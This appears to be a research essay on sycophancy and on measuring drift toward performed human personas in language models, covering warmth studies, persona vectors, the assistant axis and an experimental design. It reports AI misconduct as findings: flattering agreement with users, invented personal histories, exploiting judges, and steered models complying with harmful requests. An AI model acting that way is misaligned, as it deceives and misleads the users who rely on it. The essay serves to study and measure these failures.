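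OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had introduced a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also notes that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

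The tests before release also relied on what users liked, and such a measure can't reveal a fault that makes users like the model more. A small group of users tried the new model and responded well to it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update based on the other results.

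OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company has not published a comparison in which only the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differs. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a model can become sycophantic while users rate it highly, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs data contributed.

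Other research supports the link. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes work by Sharma and colleagues in which answers that matched a user's stated view often received higher preference ratings. It also summarises a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and other researchers, who found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. People also reassure one another, but the models did so considerably more than this human baseline, so the result counts as overshoot. It did not require any judge to mistake the models for people.

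Newer models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight assistants in 390 conversations designed to draw out sycophancy. Failure rates ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and five of the eight failed in about half of the conversations or more. Of the failures that the evaluators cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss most of them. Instructing the models to be factual reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them worse in a separate set of 110 conversations in which the user deserved some support. Grok, the least sycophantic model, was the worst at these even without the instruction.

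Sycophancy also depends on the subject. Anthropic studied how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance and named two exceptions to the general pattern, in a passage the developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. In both areas, it is hard to prove an answer wrong, and people may be hurt by one they don't like.

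### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to sound warmer does harm. They took real conversations with chatbots, had the replies rewritten to be warmer while keeping their content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. They tracked the change with a score of the same kind as HumT, which measures whether a text sounds more like a friend or mentor than a stranger or examiner.

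The warm models made more mistakes on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates on plain questions ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but shrank to 5.2 points when the user showed deference or admiration towards the model. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the usual effect.

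Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The researchers conclude that warmth itself caused most of the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as in the original study, with the replies either made warm or left unchanged. Training on the unchanged replies hurt performance about as much as training on the warm ones. On TruthfulQA, for example, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long chat conversations and short test questions, since training on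 examples closer to the test tasks did much less harm.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The cold control in the earlier study used larger models, including Llama 70B and GPT-4o, while two of the three models in the later study had only 8 billion parameters. Small models seem easier to damage, and in the earlier study only the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost general knowledge after warm training. A cold, direct style may also improve accuracy by itself, which would hide some of the harm from fine-tuning, so unaltered replies are the better control.

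The later study still contains some evidence against warmth. When Shi and colleagues trained on examples suited to the tasks, one version was warm throughout, while the other was warm only for emotional support and otherwise direct, firm or professional. The table shows scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone fitted to the task |
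|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The model that was warm throughout was the least honest in each row. The test had only 125 questions, so the small gap for DeepSeek could be due to chance, but the large gap for Qwen could not. Constant warmth therefore appears to reduce honesty somewhat, even when the training data suit the task. The loss of factual accuracy is more doubtful, at least for small models.

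Both groups trained their models mainly on examples written to be warm, rather than on preferences. Their results are therefore better evidence of how warmth affects a model than of whether preference training makes it warm. Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred answers in preference datasets were less warm, more distant and less human in tone, which suggests that training on them would not make a model warmer.

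### A human, an assistant or a flatterer

These signals favour three different characters. Suppose a user writes that they have quit a steady job to sell candles and asks whether it was a good idea. A model playing a stereotyped human might answer "lol brave, my cousin tried that". A stereotyped assistant would give a balanced list of risks and opportunities under headings. A flatterer would call the decision courageous and congratulate the user on trusting their instincts.

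Only the first reply would do well in a Turing test, and only the third depends on what the user hopes to hear. A hired annotator comparing answers to someone else's question has less reason to enjoy the flattery than the person who resigned. This may be why OpenAI worried more about thumbs-up data from users than about its main reward. The difference is one of degree, because Sharma and colleagues found a reward for agreement in data that included ordinary preference comparisons.

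| Character | Signal that favours it | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped human | Verdicts on who is human | Wins of GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, and of profiles selected to seem human | Training on people's verdicts, with a human population for comparison |
| Stereotyped assistant | Choices of the better answer | Lower HumT scores after DPO, and typicality bias | A test that separates preferences from supervised examples |
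| Flatterer | Approval from the user who asked | The GPT-4o update, and the excess of endorsement over people's | A comparison that changes only the user-feedback reward |

The character that preference training rewards can overlap with a humanlike one. In models' answers, HumT, a measure of human tone, has a correlation of 0.87 with social closeness and 0.45 with warmth. Rewarding a model for sounding close to the user would probably also make it sound more human. But imitating a person doesn't require flattery. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters with different personalities. In nine of them, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. Yet most of the models were less sycophantic when playing a character than in their default manner, which suggests that flattery is more typical of the assistant than of the people it might imitate.

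### Developers' stated aims and companion products

Developers of general assistants describe a friendly character but do not ask it to pass for a person. Ibrahim and colleagues (April 2026) report that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users. In 2025, OpenAI described a default personality that is useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and admitted that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects.

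Training can reward behaviour that a developer says it wants to avoid. OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. A developer's aims can also conflict with each other, since an engaging answer and an honest one may differ most when the user is upset.

Preference and humanness are most likely to coincide in companion products such as Replika and Character.ai, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as designed for friendship and romantic intimacy. Someone who wants a friend may prefer the reply that sounds most like one, and may want the pleasantries that get in the way of a coding question. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people favour more empathetic language when they want emotional support. The company behind *Echo-N1* trained its companion on rewards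 for both empathy and humanness, so it evidently expected the two goals to be compatible.

*CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, found that companion models failed mainly by offering warmth in place of substance. It scored warmth separately from another condition companions had to meet, and warmth could rise while that condition remained unmet. Its developers blame a loop in which preference training rewards warmth and evaluations with a single overall score reward it again. The benchmark measures finished models, though, so it can't confirm that preference training caused the fault. Each test also covers a single session, while trust in a companion develops over many.

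This work does not test whether companion users prefer the replies they would judge most human. A user might want a companion that remembers everything, answers at once and never gets bored, and few friends are like that. A study could ask some users which of two replies is better, ask others from the same group which one a person wrote, and measure how often the answers agree. If they usually do, a companion company could train a performed human persona without asking judges which replies a person wrote.

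## How to measure drift toward a performed persona

A humanness score rises as a model becomes more like people, but it can keep rising after the model overshoots human behaviour. In the slang example, people use slang in 30% of their messages, and the fixed judge's score kept rising after the model passed that rate. A researcher therefore can't tell from the score alone when the model matched people.

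A classifier trained afresh at each stage would mark it. If it sees one message at a time, half of them from people, its best possible accuracy is

½ + ½ × |human rate − model rate|.

Accuracy is 64% when the model uses slang 2% of the time, falls to 50% at 30%, which matches the human rate, and rises to 80% at 90%.

Turing test results have the same ambiguity. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a paper about AI copies of people's personalities, proposes measuring a judge's advantage over guessing as

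|2 × accuracy − 1|,

which treats a judge who is always wrong as no more fooled than one who is always right. The persona prompt that raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% also raised judges' advantage from 0.28 to 0.46, so it made the model easier to distinguish from people.

An advantage of zero wouldn't prove a match either, because judges can overlook evidence in the text. Measuring drift requires evidence about what the model does and, where possible, what people do. The table lists four ways to get it.

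| Measurement | Inputs | Procedure | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Texts by the model and by a matched human sample | Count traits, compare writers, train a classifier | Size and direction of differences | Topics or instructions may differ too |
| Caricature score | The model's texts for a group and for an unspecified person | Measure how far the group's texts exaggerate its typical language | Degree of exaggeration | No human data |
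| Internal direction | Activity inside the model during contrasting answers | Subtract the averages, then track movement along the difference | Position on a trait | The direction may also reflect other traits |
| Behavioural checks | Questions about the model's life and tastes, over many turns | Count false claims and contradictions | Rates of invention and inconsistency | Open role play can look like deception |

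### Comparison with a matched human sample

People and the model answer the same prompts, with the same instructions and length limits. Researchers then measure traits such as typos, slang, message length and mentions of family. To test for overshoot, they check whether the model shows more or less of each trait than people do.

Evaluations should also compare how much individuals vary. Suppose 100 people send 20 messages each, and 30% of all the messages contain slang. If everyone uses slang at the same rate, the number of messages with slang per person has a standard deviation of about 2. If 30 people always use slang and the other 70 never do, the standard deviation is about 9. A model that always plays one character will show the smaller spread, even if its average matches the human average.

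Counting can miss traits that nobody thought to count, so a classifier is a useful addition. *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models* (2023) defines a machine as undetectable in a given context if even the best possible classifier does hardly better than chance. Researchers have only the best classifier they have managed to train, so although high accuracy proves a difference, low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is weak.

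Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues combined both approaches in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025). They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They trained a classifier to separate these replies from real messages, measured features such as word length, emoji use and toxicity, and compared the meaning of each reply with that of what the user had actually written.

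When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was at least 85% accurate for every model on every platform. The description made little difference or made the replies slightly easier to detect. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Examples of a user's writing evidently help a model imitate that user more than a description does. After the researchers had tried every method, the classifier was still right 70 to 80% of the time, and emotional tone remained one of the clearest differences.

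Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest models to detect when given only a description, yet they differed from people in more topics and emotions than most other models. A developer who tracked only the classifier's accuracy would have missed these differences.

Pagan and colleagues also ran a mild version of training for humanness. They generated 20 replies to each post and kept the one that a second classifier, based on the counted features, scored as most human. This usually lowered the main classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. They conclude that sounding human and saying what the person said are competing goals.

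Their figures support this less clearly than it seems. On Bluesky, median similarity to the real replies fell from 0.34 to 0.28 when they switched to the richer prompts that best fooled the classifier, then rose to 0.32 when they chose the most human-seeming of 20 replies. Selecting for humanness therefore did no further harm. A single real reply is also an imperfect target, since the same user might have answered differently on another day. Without a second reply from each person, nobody knows how similar a perfect imitation would be.

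Differences in subject may also have raised the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers compared the models' replies with randomly chosen real messages, not with real replies to the same posts. A stricter test would pair each model reply with a real reply to the same post.

### Caricature and flattened groups

In *CoMPosT* (2023), Cheng, Piccardi and Yang proposed a way to measure exaggeration without a human sample. They treat a simulated person as a caricature if the text differs noticeably from what the model writes for an unspecified person on the same topic and also exaggerates the language the model associates with that person's group. In an invented example, a model writes a retired farmer's comment on phone prices. If the comment is mostly about tractors and the weather, the model is writing about farmers in general instead of phones. The paper found that GPT-4 was most prone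 to caricature when it simulated political and marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

The same method could compare a model told to write as a human with the same model writing as itself. It needs only model-generated text, so it is practical to run at every stage of training. Its main weakness is that it doesn't compare that text with human writing. If farmers really bring up the weather whenever they discuss prices, an accurate simulation will get a high caricature score. A rising score is a reason to collect human data, but it can't show that the model exaggerates human behaviour.

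More recent work has found that making a model more like a group can make its imitations of the group's members more alike. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of a small Qwen model to make it act more like a chatbot's user and less like an assistant. They also gave the model profiles of individual students to imitate, covering 28 features of how those students wrote and worked. Another model then compared four versions of each conversation, which ranged from unaltered to strongly altered, and ranked them by how distinctly they expressed a feature of the profile.

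The most strongly altered version came last 38% of the time for writing style and 39% for ways of interacting, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A general push toward "user" had partly obscured the particular user's traits. Averages over all the conversations might not reveal this, so a test for drift should include several distinct characters and check whether they stay distinct.

### Directions inside the model

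As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average these lists over many answers and look for a pattern that accompanies a trait. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors on this basis in 2025. As Lambert explains, they start from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. One model writes some prompts that encourage the trait and others that suppress it, and the model under study answers under both. The persona vector is

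v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

To see where a new answer falls, researchers project its activations a onto this direction:

position = (a · v) / |v|.

Researchers can check whether the direction v affects the trait by adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it writes (called steering) and seeing whether the trait becomes stronger.

According to Lambert, the projection at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait. Projections can also identify training examples likely to change a model's character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes evidence that persona vectors predict the personality changes caused by fine-tuning on a narrow task, which is close to what a test for drift has to do.

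Using one vector throughout training requires its meaning to stay fairly constant, and some evidence suggests it does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found usable vectors after only 0.22% of a 7-billion-parameter model's initial training, and these early vectors could still steer the finished model. But the earliest ones were only loosely aligned with the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3), so it would be safer to extract the vector before and after humanness training and check that the two agree.

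In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe what may be the most relevant direction for humanness. They had three open models answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again as themselves. The axis is a model's average activation when answering as itself minus its average activation across the roles it fully adopted. It closely matches the main way the roles differ from one another.

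Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to invent identities. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, the steered model claimed to be Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience. Llama 3.3 70B invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma 2 27B invented nonhuman ones more often.

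A model can move away from the assistant end of the axis without becoming more like a person. The far end includes bards, ghosts and leviathans, and strong steering toward it made some models speak like mystics. The assistant end also has human associations. When Lu and colleagues steered models that had not yet been trained as assistants toward that end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

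In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next answer well. Anyone comparing a model before and after training should therefore use the same conversations, or a change of topic could look like drift.

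Lu and colleagues also tested whether this movement predicts harm. They gave the model a role and asked an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The farther the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since the model complied more often as a demon than as an angel at a similar distance.

Jeong and colleagues' direction targets resemblance to people more directly. They had a model reflect on 720 conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. In 3,150 simulated tutoring conversations, position along this direction had a correlation of 0.43 with similarity to real students, or 0.31 after controlling for message length. The correlation was only 0.20, before that control, for similarity in how students interacted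 rather than how they wrote. The direction is therefore useful as a warning sign but a poor replacement for comparing the text with real students' messages.

Some traits are also hard to extract with this method. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two models. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write "evil" answers, so they had nothing to subtract from. They solved this by taking the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model that would write such answers. A model that refuses to claim it has lived a human life could cause the same problem.

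Directions for different traits may also overlap. Lambert reports that one group found the directions for the five main personality traits nearly independent, but *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites another group that found them dependent. If they do overlap, part of what looks like an increase in a model's warmth may be the model becoming more outgoing.

These problems make it important to check internal measures against behaviour, as *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does. It compares the projection with another model's rating of the same answer and with a choice, such as how much money the model shares in a game. For humanness, the equivalent choice could be whether the model claims to have had a childhood.

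### Invented lives and long conversations

Chatbots have made up personal experiences during ordinary use. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) includes examples of Meta's chatbot offering someone an almost new air conditioner that it "never ended up using" and Google's Gemini describing its experience of eating pizza.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test that can count such claims. A model playing a user opens with one of 960 prompts, many of them questions such as what the chatbot most enjoyed doing as a child, and the conversation continues for five turns. Three other models then check each reply for claims to a body, a personal history or feelings, and for relationship-building behaviour such as empathy.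 A behaviour counts if at least two of the three find it.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening exchange, so a test with single questions would miss many of them. To check that the behaviours affect real users, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk to a version of Gemini prompted to show either many or few of them. People rated the version that showed many 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the version that showed few 3.25. The researchers suggest that developers use the test to track how training changes a model.

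It makes sense to count a model's false claims about itself in three settings: with no role, in a role the user has asked for, and when a user in either setting sincerely asks whether the claim is true. The human rate is a poor comparison because nearly everyone can truthfully describe a childhood, while a model could match them only by inventing one. An invented childhood is harmless in a requested story, but a performed persona is most troubling when the model defends such a claim to a user who sincerely questions it.

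Another simple check is to ask for the same fact in many separate conversations. A person names the same home town every time, but a model that makes one up may name a different town in each conversation. A judge who sees only one conversation couldn't notice this. However, training could teach a model to repeat a single false biography, so consistency doesn't show that a claim is true.

Long conversations can change a model's character without any further training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a Llama 2 model drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *ContextEcho* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues measured such drift without disturbing the conversation. They copied a session at some point, asked the model a question about itself in the copy, and then discarded it. They also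 asked the model the same question after meaningless filler of the same length, so that length alone couldn't explain a difference between the answers.

In one long coding session, 17 of 23 models moved away from the usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might name Python as its favourite language. The change was often present at the earliest point tested and did not build up steadily. Sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the cause was probably realistic coding work in general.

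This test detects departures from the assistant's manner in any direction, and a model saying it likes Python is very different from a model claiming it had a childhood. But the copying method works with any question, so developers could use it to ask a trained model about its family or home town at the start, middle and end of the same conversation.

### An illustrative overshoot index

For traits that have a meaningful human rate, a simple index can show how far training has moved a model relative to people. It is offered here only as an illustration and is not an established measure:

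(trained rate − starting rate) / (human rate − starting rate).

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now matches people. Values between 0 and 1 mean it has moved part of the way, values above 1 mean it has overshot, and negative values mean it has moved away from people. If a model uses slang in 2% of its messages before training and 90% after, and people use it in 30%, the index is (90 - 2) / (30 - 2), or 3.1.

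This example calculates the index from the results of Jeong and colleagues, although they steered their model instead of training it. They counted how often messages from real and simulated mathematics students showed four behaviours typical of someone who is struggling.

| Behaviour | Real students | Before steering | After strong steering | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% | −3.1 |
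| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 0.9 |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% | −4.0 |
| Clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% | 0.05 |

Steering brought misunderstandings close to the human rate but barely changed the excess of questions. Jeong and colleagues describe the doubts and mistakes as overshooting. The index also shows that the model was above the human rate for both before steering, so steering only moved it farther away.

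The table also shows a flaw in the index. The model's starting rate for mistakes was only 3 points from the human rate, and dividing by such a small number makes the result look extreme. If the two rates were equal, the index would be undefined. It should therefore always appear alongside the three rates, with a margin of error. The index covers only averages, so it can't detect a loss of variety between characters.

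### A full experiment

The most direct test of the thesis would be to train copies of one model on different rewards and compare each copy with the same people. Researchers would first collect pairs of replies, one by a person and one by the starting model, and label each pair in three ways.

| Run | Label | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | The reply that judges think a human wrote | Training for judged humanlikeness |
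| True sources | The reply that a human did write | The effect of maximising without the judges' mistakes |
| Plain preferences | The reply that people think is better | Ordinary preference training |

Researchers would train a reward model on each set of labels and leave it fixed. They would use the same prompts, training method and penalty for moving away from the starting model in every run, and repeat each run several times to separate real effects from chance. Ordinary preference data usually compare two machine answers, so a further run on a standard dataset would show whether the third result holds there too.

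The researchers would save about ten checkpoints, or copies of the model, during each run. They should space these by divergence from the starting model rather than by training steps. Otherwise, a reward that changes the model faster could look more prone to overshoot.

The human reference group has to be fixed before training, and the reward can't use any of its messages. Suppose the group has 300 people who write 20 messages each. If everyone uses slang in 30% of their messages, the standard error of the group's rate is 0.6 percentage points. If 30% of people always use slang and the rest never do, it is 2.6 points, because further messages from the same person add no information. Recruiting more people is therefore more useful than collecting more messages from each.

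One group of people should chat normally, and a second group should earn money for convincing judges that they are human. The first group shows how people usually behave. The second group may also use more slang and personal details. If they do, their behaviour shows how much of the model's exaggeration comes from trying to win.

At each checkpoint, new judges would compare the model with people from both groups. No judge or model used in the training reward could take part in this comparison, since the trained model may have learned to exploit them. The researchers would also train a new classifier, count traits and false claims, and measure the model's positions along internal directions. They should list the traits in advance, including some that judges ignore. If all the traits change equally, the judges' ideas about people are probably not the cause.

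| Measurement | If the thesis is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate over ordinary people | Rises well above 50% | Rises to about 50% and levels off |
| Traits that judges credit | Pass the human rates | Approach the human rates and stop |
| New classifier's accuracy | Stays high, or falls and then rises | Falls toward 50% |
| Variety between characters | Narrower than between people | Similar to that between people |

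The results would support the thesis most strongly if the verdict run produced all four results in the left-hand column and the other two runs showed little or no overshoot. Equal overshoot in the true-source run would suggest that maximisation itself causes the overshoot. If the plain-preference run showed the same exaggerated human traits, the question the judges were asked would matter less than the thesis implies.

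If the model stayed far below every human rate but training had barely changed it, the result would be inconclusive. The researchers would have to keep training until the reward levelled off or the text stopped making sense. If the text became strange in ways that match no human trait, as with the ranting companion chatbot, the model would have exploited its judge without learning a stereotype.

A cheaper first step, with no new training, would be to compare Hasan and colleagues' trained models with their human patients.

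### Which people to compare with

All these comparisons depend on which people the model is compared with, because no single distribution represents everyone. Suppose older adults use slang in 10% of their messages and students in 50%, and a model goes from 2% to 30%. Its index is 3.5 for the older adults and 0.6 for the students, so the same training has overshot the first group's rate and fallen short of the second's. If the two groups are the same size, the model matches their combined average even though its rate is far from that of either group.

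The clearest evidence of overshoot is a rate higher than that of every plausible comparison group. A model that used slang in 90% of its messages would exceed both groups here. When the groups' rates differ, researchers should report each rate separately and say which group the model was meant to resemble.

As well as matching the group, a reference sample should come from the situation in which people will use the model. In Pagan and colleagues' experiments, the models' replies were harder to detect on X than on Reddit or Bluesky, and the features that distinguished them from human replies differed by platform. People who chat with a stranger for a university study may also write more carefully than they do to friends.

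Researchers also have to decide whom to include in the human sample. If they recruit only fluent native speakers, a model could move away from how other people write and no measure would detect it. Judges and detectors already tend to mistake some people's writing for a machine's, and the sample should include enough of those people to analyse separately. Norms also differ between cultures. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that their test relies on English-language and Western research, and that expectations about empathy and emotional expression may not carry over to other cultures.

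Comparing a model with a single person avoids the need to choose a population. Brunet argues that a good copy should match the range of things the person might have said, not one particular reply. Measuring that range requires asking the person similar questions more than once to learn how much their answers vary. This approach suits models built to stand in for specific users, like those of Wang and colleagues.

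A general assistant has no such person to match, and its developers may not want it to resemble any group. Human rates still help describe its behaviour, but an index of 1 is then a reference point, not a goal. For example, people make typos, but few users would want an assistant to make them.
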